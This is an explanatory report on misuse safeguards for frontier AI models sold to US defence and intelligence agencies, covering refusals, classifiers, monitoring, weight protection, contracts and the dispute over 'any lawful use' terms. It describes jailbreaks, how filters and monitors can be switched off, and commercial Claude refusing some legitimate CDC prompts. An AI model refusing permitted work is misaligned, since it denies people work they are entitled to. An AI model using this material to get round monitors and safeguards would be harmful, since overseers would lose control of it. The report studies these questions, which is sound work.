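# Misuse safeguards for frontier AI models supplied to government and national-security customers

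## What misuse safeguards are and how governments buy frontier models

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems on the market at a given time. A few companies build them. Anthropic sells the Claude models, OpenAI sells the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Google sells Gemini, and xAI (now part of SpaceX) sells Grok. A model that can tutor a chemistry student can also help someone trying to make a nerve agent, so the companies restrict what the public can get out of it. These restrictions are called misuse safeguards. Some are written rules, and others are technical measures: trained behaviour, filters, monitoring and control over who gets access. The strictest ones cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and cyber attacks.

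Governments buy the same models. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Department of Defense over limits on military use. (The Trump administration has called it the Department of War since September 2025.) Safeguards designed for the public suit these customers poorly, because an analyst who studies a foreign nerve-agent programme asks a model much the same questions as a poisoner would, often on a network that the model's maker cannot monitor.

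### One request, six layers

One example of misuse is a user asking a model how to produce a nerve agent in quantity. Anthropic is the easiest company to use for this example because two courts have had to describe its protections in some detail.

The usage policy is the supplier's written list of forbidden uses, which the user accepts on signing up. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* (2025), for instance, revised rules on cybersecurity and on agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) took effect on 15 September 2025. The policy does not itself block requests. Somebody who asks about nerve agents has broken a contract, but the other layers determine whether the model answers. The policy is also the easiest layer to change for one customer, since it only takes a different contract. In its help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), Anthropic offers to tailor the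 rules to a government customer's mission and legal powers. It first considers how well the model suits the task, what the agency may lawfully do, whether the agency will keep talking to Anthropic, what precautions exist against misuse and mistakes, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under.

The next layer is the model's trained refusals. During training, the developer reinforces the behaviour of declining certain requests, which changes the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Anthropic has blocked Claude from tasks such as making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude on a "constitution" of general principles, such as balancing helpfulness against harm, as Judge Katsas explained for the majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court's ruling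 in a parallel case. Only the developer controls this layer, and it can't be switched off for a single customer. An agency that wants different refusals needs a government variant, a version that the developer has trained or configured separately. Anthropic's is called Claude Gov, and the Department of Defense has used it since March 2025.

In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public-health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's mission. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence in the record that the CDC suspected malice or even negligence.

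Refusals fail often enough that developers do not rely on them alone, because people find jailbreaks, wordings that get a trained model to answer anyway. Developers also use misuse classifiers, separate models that screen prompts and answers. In a plan from October 2024 that Anthropic (2026) still publishes, one classifier scores the user's prompt. Another scores the answer word by word as the model produces it, so the service can intervene before a harmful answer, such as a nerve-agent recipe, is complete. Whoever runs the service controls the classifiers. Because they are separate software, the operator can exempt one account without removing the filter for everyone else, and Anthropic grants such exemptions to trusted users.

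Account monitoring detects misuse after the fact. Anthropic's plan has a small, cheap model scan the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model, which can take longer because no user is waiting for its reply. This layer might catch a user who splits one dangerous question into many that look harmless. Penalties range from throttling to suspension and permanent loss of access, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. Whoever holds the logs controls the monitoring, and the government version differs sharply from the public one in this respect. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but the monitor cannot block anything or alter the model's behaviour. Anthropic cannot see the scores, so they are useful only if someone in the government reads them.

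Customer vetting comes before the other layers of safeguards and determines how many of them apply to a given customer. Under Anthropic's plan, a customer who wants looser settings is assessed on whether they are trustworthy overall and whether the use is beneficial. Customers who pass get tiered access, meaning capabilities or answers that the public does not get. The supplier checks each customer individually. The government also does some vetting of suppliers. Anthropic waited 18 months for the Top Secret facility clearance that allowed it to support classified projects.

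All of these layers except the trained refusals work only when requests pass through a hosted service. A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without classifiers or monitoring and can retrain it not to refuse. The last layer is therefore protection of the weights themselves. Anthropic's plan includes requiring more than one person to approve access, temporary permissions, hardware keys, and fake weights as bait for intruders. Whoever hosts a copy has to protect it. A deployment on a national-security system puts a working copy where, as the court found, Anthropic has no access, so the government and its contractors must do the daily work of guarding it.

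### Capability thresholds

Developers reserve their stronger safeguards for models that reach capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that the developer defines in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes this principle as an if-then commitment: if a model's biological skills could help create dangerous weapons, then the model must have stricter safeguards against misuse and theft.

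Anthropic originally graded risk by AI Safety Level (ASL), with a matching set of protections for each level. ASL-3, which Anthropic first activated in May 2025, meant classifiers, vetted exemptions and tighter security. In its February 2026 policy rewrite, Anthropic stopped using the levels as its organising scheme because it no longer thought it could specify far ahead which tests and protections a future model would need. "ASL-3" remains the name of a set of protections.

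The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. A model crosses it if it can replace the scarce experts whom a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic estimates that there are perhaps hundreds of these experts in the world. The policy's table describes the thresholds in words instead of using these labels, but ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* links CB-2 to the novel-weapons threshold in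 its record of the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic promises to keep up the ASL-3 protections for CB-1 and to apply protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses, for CB-2.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open new ones. The Decoder reported that a High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development too. OpenAI applies these levels to the "tracked categories" in its *Preparedness Framework*: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Nuclear and radiological capability is not a tracked category; OpenAI is still developing threat models and tests for it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could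 not rule out Critical cyber capability in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical on 1 September.

A capability threshold depends on the model, not the buyer, so a model that has crossed CB-1 has still crossed it when the customer is an intelligence agency. The developer can, however, adjust the safeguards that follow for that agency. Anthropic's public documents are hard to reconcile on how far it will do so. Its help page on exceptions, dated March 2026, limits them to ASL-2 models, which appears to exclude its strongest models, and keeps the bans on weapons design and "malicious cyber operations". Yet according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the policy for Department of Defense work already permitted offensive cyber operations by January 2026. Perhaps the word "malicious"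 explains the difference. Either way, the help page is not a reliable guide to the terms a particular agency has signed.

### How the purchase works

On 14 July 2025 the Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The department may pay far less than that maximum. The office wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows" for a variety of mission areas (CDAO, 2025). In these workflows, a model carries out a chain of tasks with little supervision.

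The legal form was the other transaction agreement, a binding agreement that is neither an ordinary procurement contract nor a grant. Congress allows the department to use it for prototypes, and most of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for normal federal purchases, does not apply. The two sides can therefore negotiate many terms that a standard contract would settle for them. If the department chose the companies competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can move on to a production deal without holding a new competition. Safeguards thus depend heavily on what each company managed to negotiate, which outsiders have trouble finding out. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of paperwork, many of them heavily redacted, that its reporters had to sue to get.

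Those pages describe an arrangement closer to a joint project than a software licence. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". The department could brief them on missions and threats and supply test data. The companies would report on how their models perform, forecast the risks of coming models and join tabletop exercises. Later amendments widened the work. OpenAI's amendment, dated 27 February 2026, covers classified networks and has company engineers working inside military commands. The government blacked out everything under its heading "System Oversight".

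Agencies can also get frontier models without a direct agreement of their own. CDAO also listed access through Ask Sage, a vendor whose product runs the Army's language-model workspace, and through data platforms such as the Maven Smart System, which the contractor Palantir supplies. Cloud companies resell models too. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced two Claude 3 models on Amazon's marketplace for the intelligence agencies and on Amazon's separate government cloud. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, made its own agreement for Claude Gov in August 2025. When a sale runs through an intermediary, the intermediary accepts the usage policy, and the company that trained the model may never deal with the people who use it.

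A supplier's control over its safeguards depends on the network as much as on the contract. The department grades cloud systems by Impact Level, according to the sensitivity of the information they may hold. Level 5 is the top grade for unclassified work, including "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but is restricted by law. Level 6 is for secret information, and Level 7 is the usual label for top secret. The military's unclassified network, NIPRNet, connects to the internet. Its classified network, SIPRNet, and the top-secret one, JWICS, are air-gapped, meaning isolated from outside networks, as IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) explains. A supplier cannot read logs, suspend an account or update a classifier across an air gap from its own offices, so someone with a clearance has to carry any change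 in.

Claude received authorisation for Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025. On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements to bring seven companies onto Levels 6 and 7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026) noted that Anthropic was not among them, although the department already used its tools widely. Unclassified work has its own portal, GenAI.mil, which more than 1.3 million personnel had used by then. Suppliers and deployment methods differ between the portal and the classified systems, so the Pentagon may be using several versions of the same model.

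### Three ways of relaxing a safeguard

Reports that a company has "loosened its safeguards" for the military can refer to three different acts. The earlier example of the intelligence analyst's question about a nerve agent illustrates them.

The supplier can change the written rule. The analyst is then allowed to ask, but the model is unchanged and might still refuse. Anthropic's early exceptions for government worked this way. They permitted lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as uncovering covert influence campaigns or warning of military activity, and left the rest of the policy in place. Such a change appears only in the contract, so testing the model would not reveal it.

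Retraining changes the model itself, producing a variant that refuses less. Everyone with access to that variant gets the looser behaviour, whether or not anybody has vetted them for it, and so does anyone who steals the weights. To undo the change, the developer has to train or select another version and get it installed, which requires the customer's cooperation on an air-gapped network.

Switching off a filter is the easiest of the three to limit to specific users and to reverse. The operator can exempt the analyst's account from the classifier and end the exemption the same afternoon. The model's trained refusals remain, so an exempted user may still get no answer. However, the operator on a classified network may not be the supplier.

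Claude Gov combines all three to some degree: a looser policy, a dedicated model, and a monitor with no power to intervene. Much of the argument in court comes from failing to distinguish them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California stressed that Anthropic cannot technically enforce its usage policy on the department. The D.C. Circuit stressed that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Both can be right, because the first statement is about the contract and the second is about training. Two contract documents that The Intercept obtained are just as vague. They indicate that the department asked OpenAI to minimise refusals, which could mean retraining the model, switching off a filter or both. OpenAI and the department replied that these were drafts, released by mistake, and that the final contract has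 no such provision.

### Dates, 2024 to 2026

- January 2024: OpenAI removes the ban on "military and warfare" from its usage policy.
- February 2025: Google drops its own ban on AI for weapons and surveillance.
- March 2025: The Department of Defense begins to use Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners.
- 14 July 2025: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI win the prototype agreements.
- 9 January 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" term into the department's AI contracts.
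- 27 February 2026: President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refuses to drop two limits on military use.
- March 2026: The department designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate statutes.
- 1 May 2026: Seven other companies gain entry to Impact Levels 6 and 7.
- 8 July 2026: OpenAI publishes principles for national-security work, including a bar on directing autonomous weapons, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
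- 27 August 2026: The California court rules one of the two designations unlawful.
- 31 August 2026: Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini on GenAI.mil, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.
- 10 September 2026: Under Secretary Emil Michael puts the move of classified work off Anthropic at about 90% complete, as reported by Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.
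- 25 September 2026: The D.C. Circuit upholds the other designation, by two votes to one in the count of Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).
- 18 November 2026: The government urges the full D.C. Circuit to refuse Anthropic a rehearing, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

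## What defence and intelligence customers require

Most of what the public knows about the demands of American national-security customers comes from four sets of documents, all from 2026. They are a strategy memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in January, a wider memorandum that President Trump signed in June, a disputed contract document concerning OpenAI, and a standard clause for federal AI purchases, which the General Services Administration (GSA) has published in three versions. The phrase "any lawful use" covers only part of what these documents demand. Some of the terms would change only the contract, while others would affect the filters, the monitoring or the model itself.

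### Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026

The Department of War (2026) sent the strategy to senior commanders and agency heads as a six-page order. Most of it is about speed, data and computing power. It covers suppliers' rules in a few sentences on the fifth page, in a paragraph on "Responsible AI" where Hegseth rejects "Utopian Idealism".

There he told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment 180 days, which ended on 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" wording into any contract through which the department procures AI services. That presumably includes purchases through resellers and data platforms, so the wording could affect developers that never negotiate with the department. The rationale is that the law and the chain of command should limit military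 use, without a second set of limits from a company.

Read literally, Hegseth's demand for an "any lawful use" term applies only to the usage policy. He wrote nothing about refusals or misuse classifiers. Whether a supplier breaches the term when its model refuses a lawful request therefore depends on the rest of the contract, and the two sides could easily sign the same wording but interpret it differently.

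The preceding sentence of the memorandum bears more directly on the model's training. Hegseth barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and he gave CDAO, the department's AI office, 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary purchasing criterion. His stated targets were diversity, equity and inclusion and "social ideology". Refusing to discuss nerve-agent chemistry isn't ideological in any ordinary sense, but the memorandum doesn't define the term, so an official who regards a company's safety rules as ideology could try to use the benchmarks against refusals too.

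Hegseth also wants new models quickly, so CDAO must agree a delivery schedule with suppliers that gets the latest models into service within 30 days of public release. This is another primary criterion for future purchases. The deadline limits the time available to prepare several safeguards. A supplier that offers a government variant has a month after the public launch to finish training it, measure what it refuses and install it on a classified network, along with any accompanying classifier and monitor. The supplier can start before the launch because it has the model earlier than the public does, but one that starts late may be tempted to ship the public model and relax the filter, which is quicker than retraining.

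The government's own checks are under the same pressure. Hegseth named testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between a model's behaviour and what people intend it to do.

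Hegseth's memorandum also affects customer vetting. Under it, the GenAI.mil portal is to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models, at all classification levels. When companies offer tiered access to the public, someone has to decide which users need the looser settings. The memorandum includes no such step, though it does not prevent the department from adding one.

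### The work behind the demands

The memorandum names seven "Pace-Setting Projects", which help show why commercial safeguards obstruct military work. One of them, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the military's term for the steps from finding a target to striking it. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes the consumer version of ChatGPT declining a request to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. That refusal is probably right for a member of the public, but it means the tool can't do what a targeting officer needs.

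Another project, Open Arsenal, starts from technical intelligence, the study of foreign weapons and equipment, and aims at "turning intel into weapons in hours not years". A model in this role must read detailed material on how a weapon works and then help design something in response, although public usage policies restrict weapons design. If the foreign weapon is chemical or biological, even the reading stage resembles the traffic that misuse classifiers are meant to stop, and a classifier that scores only the text has no information about who wrote it or why.

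Hegseth wants models on networks at every classification level, and he authorised CDAO to direct the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose. But a commercial model cannot check a user's clearance, and if its developer has trained it to be cautious with leaked secrets, it may refuse to process an intelligence office's routine classified documents.

The words "biological", "chemical" and "nuclear" do not appear in the public text of Hegseth's memorandum or Trump's, though Hegseth's has a classified annex and Trump ordered one for his. On the public evidence, neither man asked for instructions for making such weapons. But a demand for every lawful use covers the government's lawful work on these most dangerous subjects, such as defence against nerve agents.

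### NSPM-11 and control after delivery

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It covers the intelligence agencies as well as the military, and any other agency that develops or uses national-security systems. It replaced President Biden's October 2024 memorandum and the guidance under it. NSPM-11 does not contain the phrase "any lawful use". Trump's main demand of suppliers concerns what they can do to a system after delivery.

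Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company or adversary has "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a system on which personnel depend for their missions. The qualification "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" follows the last verb, and its scope is ambiguous. If it applies to all the verbs, a supplier may keep a means of blocking certain uses as long as the government knows and agrees. If it applies only to "materially modify", the supplier may not keep any means of blocking use, even with approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring's client alert, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), quotes the passage without the qualification, which makes the requirement look stricter than it may be.

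The sentence is also about capability, and conduct doesn't come into it. A supplier that promises in writing never to switch off a fielded system would still fall short if it could do so. (Whether suppliers have any such power on classified networks is a separate question of fact.)

Account suspension is the safeguard most clearly at risk, because it prevents use. The risk to misuse classifiers is less clear and depends largely on who runs them. A filter that the government has approved and runs itself seems compatible with the order, but one that the supplier can tighten remotely probably isn't, unless the generous reading of the grammar is right.

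Trained refusals are harder to classify. They are already in the weights when the government accepts the model and work without further action by the supplier, so it would be a stretch to call them a retained capability to interfere. But suppose the developer later discovers a jailbreak that gets the model to explain how to make a nerve agent, and trains a new version that resists it. Installing that version on a fielded system would arguably be a material modification, so the developer would need the government's approval.

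Two of the memorandum's definitions bear more directly on refusals. Agencies must make sure that the AI they adopt is "steerable", meaning that its internal behaviour can be shaped towards a given set of objectives, and "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor its operation and results and take corrective action. The definitions do not specify who does the shaping or monitoring. If it is the agency, steerability could include changing what the model refuses, and controllability would move the monitoring layer from the supplier to the customer. Monitoring in Claude Gov already works roughly this way, in that Anthropic cannot see the risk scores.

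The order also places obligations on the government. Agencies have to test and verify their systems, and the Department of Defense, through the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for this. A policy on governing AI in national-security systems was due a month earlier. Trump also ordered partnerships with willing companies to protect their technology from theft and from malicious distillation, in which an outsider trains a copycat model on another model's answers. The government can offer threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises (practice attacks that look for weaknesses), and help with vetting staff and guarding data centres. The order would thus strengthen one layer of safeguards, the protection of model weights.

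Customised AI must be available across the national-security agencies where possible, and several agencies must start joint exchanges of data and models that work across separate secure networks. A variant that one agency commissioned for chemical-weapons analysts could reach users who don't do that work, unless someone restricts access each time it is shared. Sharing models this way affects customer vetting and increases the number of copies that need guarding.

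The memorandum's prohibitions are fairly limited. National-security agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", and commanders and agency heads are accountable for protecting civil liberties. The surveillance rule bars only surveillance that is already unlawful or unauthorised, so it adds little to existing law. A standard closing provision prevents anyone from suing the government for breaking the memorandum. The memorandum has no list of forbidden uses comparable to a supplier's usage policy.

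Two further provisions affect agencies' bargaining position more than the technology. Trump ordered the military and the intelligence agencies to revise their purchasing so that they can quickly bring in the best models from several suppliers, and he blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Hegseth's memorandum supports this by requiring modular systems, in which another company can plug in a replacement without the main contractor's help. An agency that can swap models has less reason to accept a supplier's terms on usage policy or filters.

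The other provision requires agencies, to the greatest extent the law permits, to terminate contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the order's policies. Agencies can terminate for default, which treats the supplier as having failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The provision also covers subcontractors, so a developer can't avoid it by selling through Palantir or a cloud company. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year for purposes such as urgent operations or testing, and must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days.

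Crowell & Moring read this provision as an order to drop companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. That goes further than the text. The order doesn't define "pattern of conduct", and the policies in question don't expressly forbid a supplier from negotiating limits before it signs. A company that remotely disabled a system twice would clearly fall under the provision, but it would be strange to apply it to one that openly asked for a ban on one kind of use and sold nothing when the government refused. Still, the Trump administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk three months earlier in a dispute over such limits, so a cautious supplier would probably read the provision as the lawyers did.

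### Document P00003 and "minimal refusal rates"

A contract document labelled P00003, which expands OpenAI's prototype agreement from the summer of 2025, explicitly calls for a model that refuses less, while neither memorandum does so explicitly. The Intercept, working with Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, obtained the document through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit.

OpenAI's deliverables in the document include testing, evaluating and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". Mission Models are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept found nothing in the heavily redacted paperwork about what the problem sets are or which requests the models should stop refusing.

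Since then, the dispute has been over whether anyone signed this text. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A separate page, signed by both OpenAI and the government on 6 February 2026, records that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003. When the reporters asked whether the version with the refusal clause was final, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed and executed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that answer because the department needed more time. Days after that, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

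OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said that the company had never agreed to such language, that the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department, and that the department removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested that the document may have been a draft, promised a full account of how it came to be released, and then stopped replying. The department's spokesman, Jacob Bliss, later said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". The Intercept disclosed that it had sued OpenAI in 2024 over the use of its articles as training data.

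OpenAI says the Department of Defense proposed the wording, and nothing in Bliss's statement contradicts that. So even if every denial is true, someone in the department wanted a model with minimal refusals and wrote that into a contract proposal. This is the clearest public evidence that the department's demands cover the model's behaviour as well as the usage policy.

It is unresolved whether OpenAI ever agreed to the clause. The signed page of 6 February shows that the parties agreed to some version of P00003, but not which one. Bliss's word "active" would still be accurate if the clause had been in force for three weeks before a later contract replaced it, although OpenAI's word "never" rules that out. A lawyer's first confirmation is some evidence, but lawyers in records cases rely on the files agencies give them, and agencies sometimes release the wrong one. Publishing the executed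 text would settle the question, but neither side has done so.

The current contract, the classified-network amendment of 27 February, has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted everything under it. The deal probably still includes something called a Mission Model, but its refusal rate is unknown.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that minimal refusal likely means "little or no safeguards on the model being used". She may be right, but a model could rarely refuse requests and still have safeguards. A refusal rate depends on which requests are counted. A model that answers every question about logistics and targeting but declines to design a pathogen could have a very low refusal rate on a typical day's work. Monitoring and weight protection could also remain in place.

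### The GSA clause, from March to October

GSA's AI clause covers anyone entitled to buy through GSA, including defence agencies. GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026, days after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The law firm Baker Botts (2026) directly connected the two events, saying that the Pentagon had demanded "any lawful use" terms from one supplier and GSA was now making them standard for all suppliers.

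Companies objected, and GSA published a much-changed draft on 17 June in its notice *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The comparison below uses the March text directly. For the June draft, it relies on two law firms' summaries, Wiley Rein's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), and on comments from an industry group, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement. The group's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) quotes the draft at length.

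| Term | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or analyses because of the supplier's "discretionary policies" | GSA removed the ban |
| Retraining | The ban does not require retraining or any change to the weights | Falls away with the ban |
| Licence | Irrevocable for the length of the contract, "for any lawful Government purpose" | Limited to the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and to commercially available features needed for it |
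| Conflict with the supplier's own policies | The clause prevails | The clause prevails |
| Weaker guardrails | Notice within seven days of identifying a change that affects lawful use | Notice within seven days of identifying any change that materially weakens them |
| Supplier's staff reading government data | Only where strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to incidents, with a log | Controls must keep staff from viewing it during normal operations |

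Baker Botts identified the targets of the March ban as system prompts (standing instructions that an operator gives the model), trust-and-safety filters and restrictions on particular uses. The sensible reading is that the ban did not cover refusals trained into the model. Such refusals reflect the developer's policy, so the ban's first sentence seems to forbid them, but the next sentence exempts the supplier from using the only reliable means of removing them. For the analyst with a question about nerve agents, the supplier would have had to switch off the classifier and remove the rule from the contract, and the model might still have refused to answer.

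The ban was a default that a supplier and an agency could negotiate away for a particular order, because the draft's last paragraph let them revise the licence section that contained it. A supplier with something the agency badly wanted might have kept its filters, but smaller sellers would have been less likely to succeed. Holders of contracts in GSA's main catalogue would have had 60 days to accept the clause or leave. Baker Botts warned that a company invoicing the government while out of compliance could face claims under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages.

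Baker Botts also pointed out a conflict within the draft. The same clause required truthful answers that acknowledge uncertainty, but some refusals exist because the developer knows the model is unreliable on a subject, so removing them may make its answers less truthful. This is a good objection to the March wording, though it has little force for the CBRN safeguards, which address the danger of correct answers.

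The June wording dropped the ban on refusals and narrowed the licence, a change that matters nearly as much. An agency that bought a model for translation could have used it for any lawful purpose under the March wording, whatever the usage policy permitted, but the June wording limited it to translation. The clause still overrode conflicting supplier policies, so an order for work that the usage policy forbids would take precedence over the policy. But that conflict could now arise only over a task the supplier had seen and priced, rather than over any lawful use.

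The Coalition, whose members sell commercial products to the government, complained that the override would force resellers to make conflicting promises. Many of them build on another company's model under standard terms they can't negotiate, so they would be promising the government that its clause prevails and the developer that its usage policy does. The Coalition asked for a safe harbour for cases where the developer refuses to cooperate. It also suggested that GSA negotiate directly with the frontier companies and publish a list of those that had accepted its terms.

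Monitoring is the layer where the June draft was arguably tougher. Developers' misuse-detection systems can flag a conversation automatically, but a person may need to read it to tell whether a question about chemicals comes from a chemist or someone planning a poisoning. The June draft required controls that prevent the contractor's staff, and any third party's, from viewing government data in normal operation. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked GSA to clarify whether this prohibited human review for safety and "abuse moderation". GSA reasonably wanted to keep government data confidential, but the controls could mean that nobody at the supplier ever reviews a suspicious session.

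GSA issued the third version of the clause on 28 September 2026. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) calls it a "final rule", but it is legally a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from existing regulations before it completes formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and GSA had incorporated some of the public's comments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect for new GSA solicitations on 19 October. Officers may also add it to existing contracts, and formal rulemaking with another round of comments will follow (MeriTalk, *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*).

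The clause now applies only where a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. According to Mondaq, the main changes from the June draft are this narrower scope, stronger protection for the contractor's existing intellectual property, and the replacement of the "unbiased AI principles" with a duty to make reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity. None of these changes deals with refusals. Contractors who resell someone else's model got less relief than they wanted. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) advises that they remain responsible even when they don't control the model.

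The October clause requires suppliers to provide commercially reasonable means of human oversight and intervention. A system that works through several steps or acts as an agent must also make a summary of the recorded steps available to the agency. An agency that reviews these summaries could find an employee misusing the model.

The clause treats foreign governments mainly as a source of risk. Suppliers must disclose whether they have modified a covered model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements. A company would have to tell its American customer if it had added refusals to satisfy a European regulator, or if it had removed refusals for an allied defence ministry and then sold the American customer the same version. The March draft would have conflicted more sharply with foreign rules. Baker Botts noted that the European Union's AI Act requires safeguards against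 harmful outputs in high-risk systems, and argued that a company selling one product in both markets might have found it impossible to comply with both.

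## The case that the law alone should limit government use

Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the Department of Defense's AI work, thinks a company selling a model to the military should accept every lawful use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this the department's contracting policy in January 2026. Both men accept some safeguards. Michael told reporters in February that "we want guardrails" as long as they are tuned for military work, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He objects to suppliers adding their own rules to those set by Congress, the president and the agencies.

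Most of the public argument comes from the dispute with Anthropic, which wanted to keep its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Michael and his allies gave several arguments against such limits, some much better than others.

### Who answers for the use of force

The first argument is that whoever decides how the military uses force must answer to voters, as elected leaders and their appointees do. When a company decides which lawful operations may use its product, its executives gain power over the use of force without that accountability, which Michael calls "not democratic".

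Palmer Luckey, who founded the arms maker Anduril, has probably made this case best. He argues that even a ban on targeting innocent civilians, which nobody would oppose, requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. Under Anthropic's terms, the company would have some say in those decisions. *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (Wiblin, 2026) rejects Luckey's conclusion but describes this as the strongest form of the argument. In Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), Luckey also complains that if five suppliers each have their own limits, planners must check every operation and every tool against five rulebooks.

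Luckey sells weapons to the department, but people with less at stake agree with much of this. Amy Zegart, a Stanford political scientist who studies intelligence, asked whether "one company, elected by nobody" should set conditions on protecting American lives. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, told The New York Times in *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* that it was "perfectly reasonable" for the department to refuse usage restrictions. In *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2026) agrees that the state should determine what counts as lawful military use.

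However, Ball and Rinehart both object to the department's decision to punish the company for saying no. The accountability argument supports the government's right to turn down a contract with limits in it, but it doesn't follow that a company must sell without them. As Wiblin puts it, democracy requires that elected leaders make decisions about national security, but it doesn't require private people to supply whatever the government wants on the government's terms. Henderson, in *Should People Be Free To Deal with the Department of War?*, similarly replies to Zegart that Anthropic was only stating its own limits.

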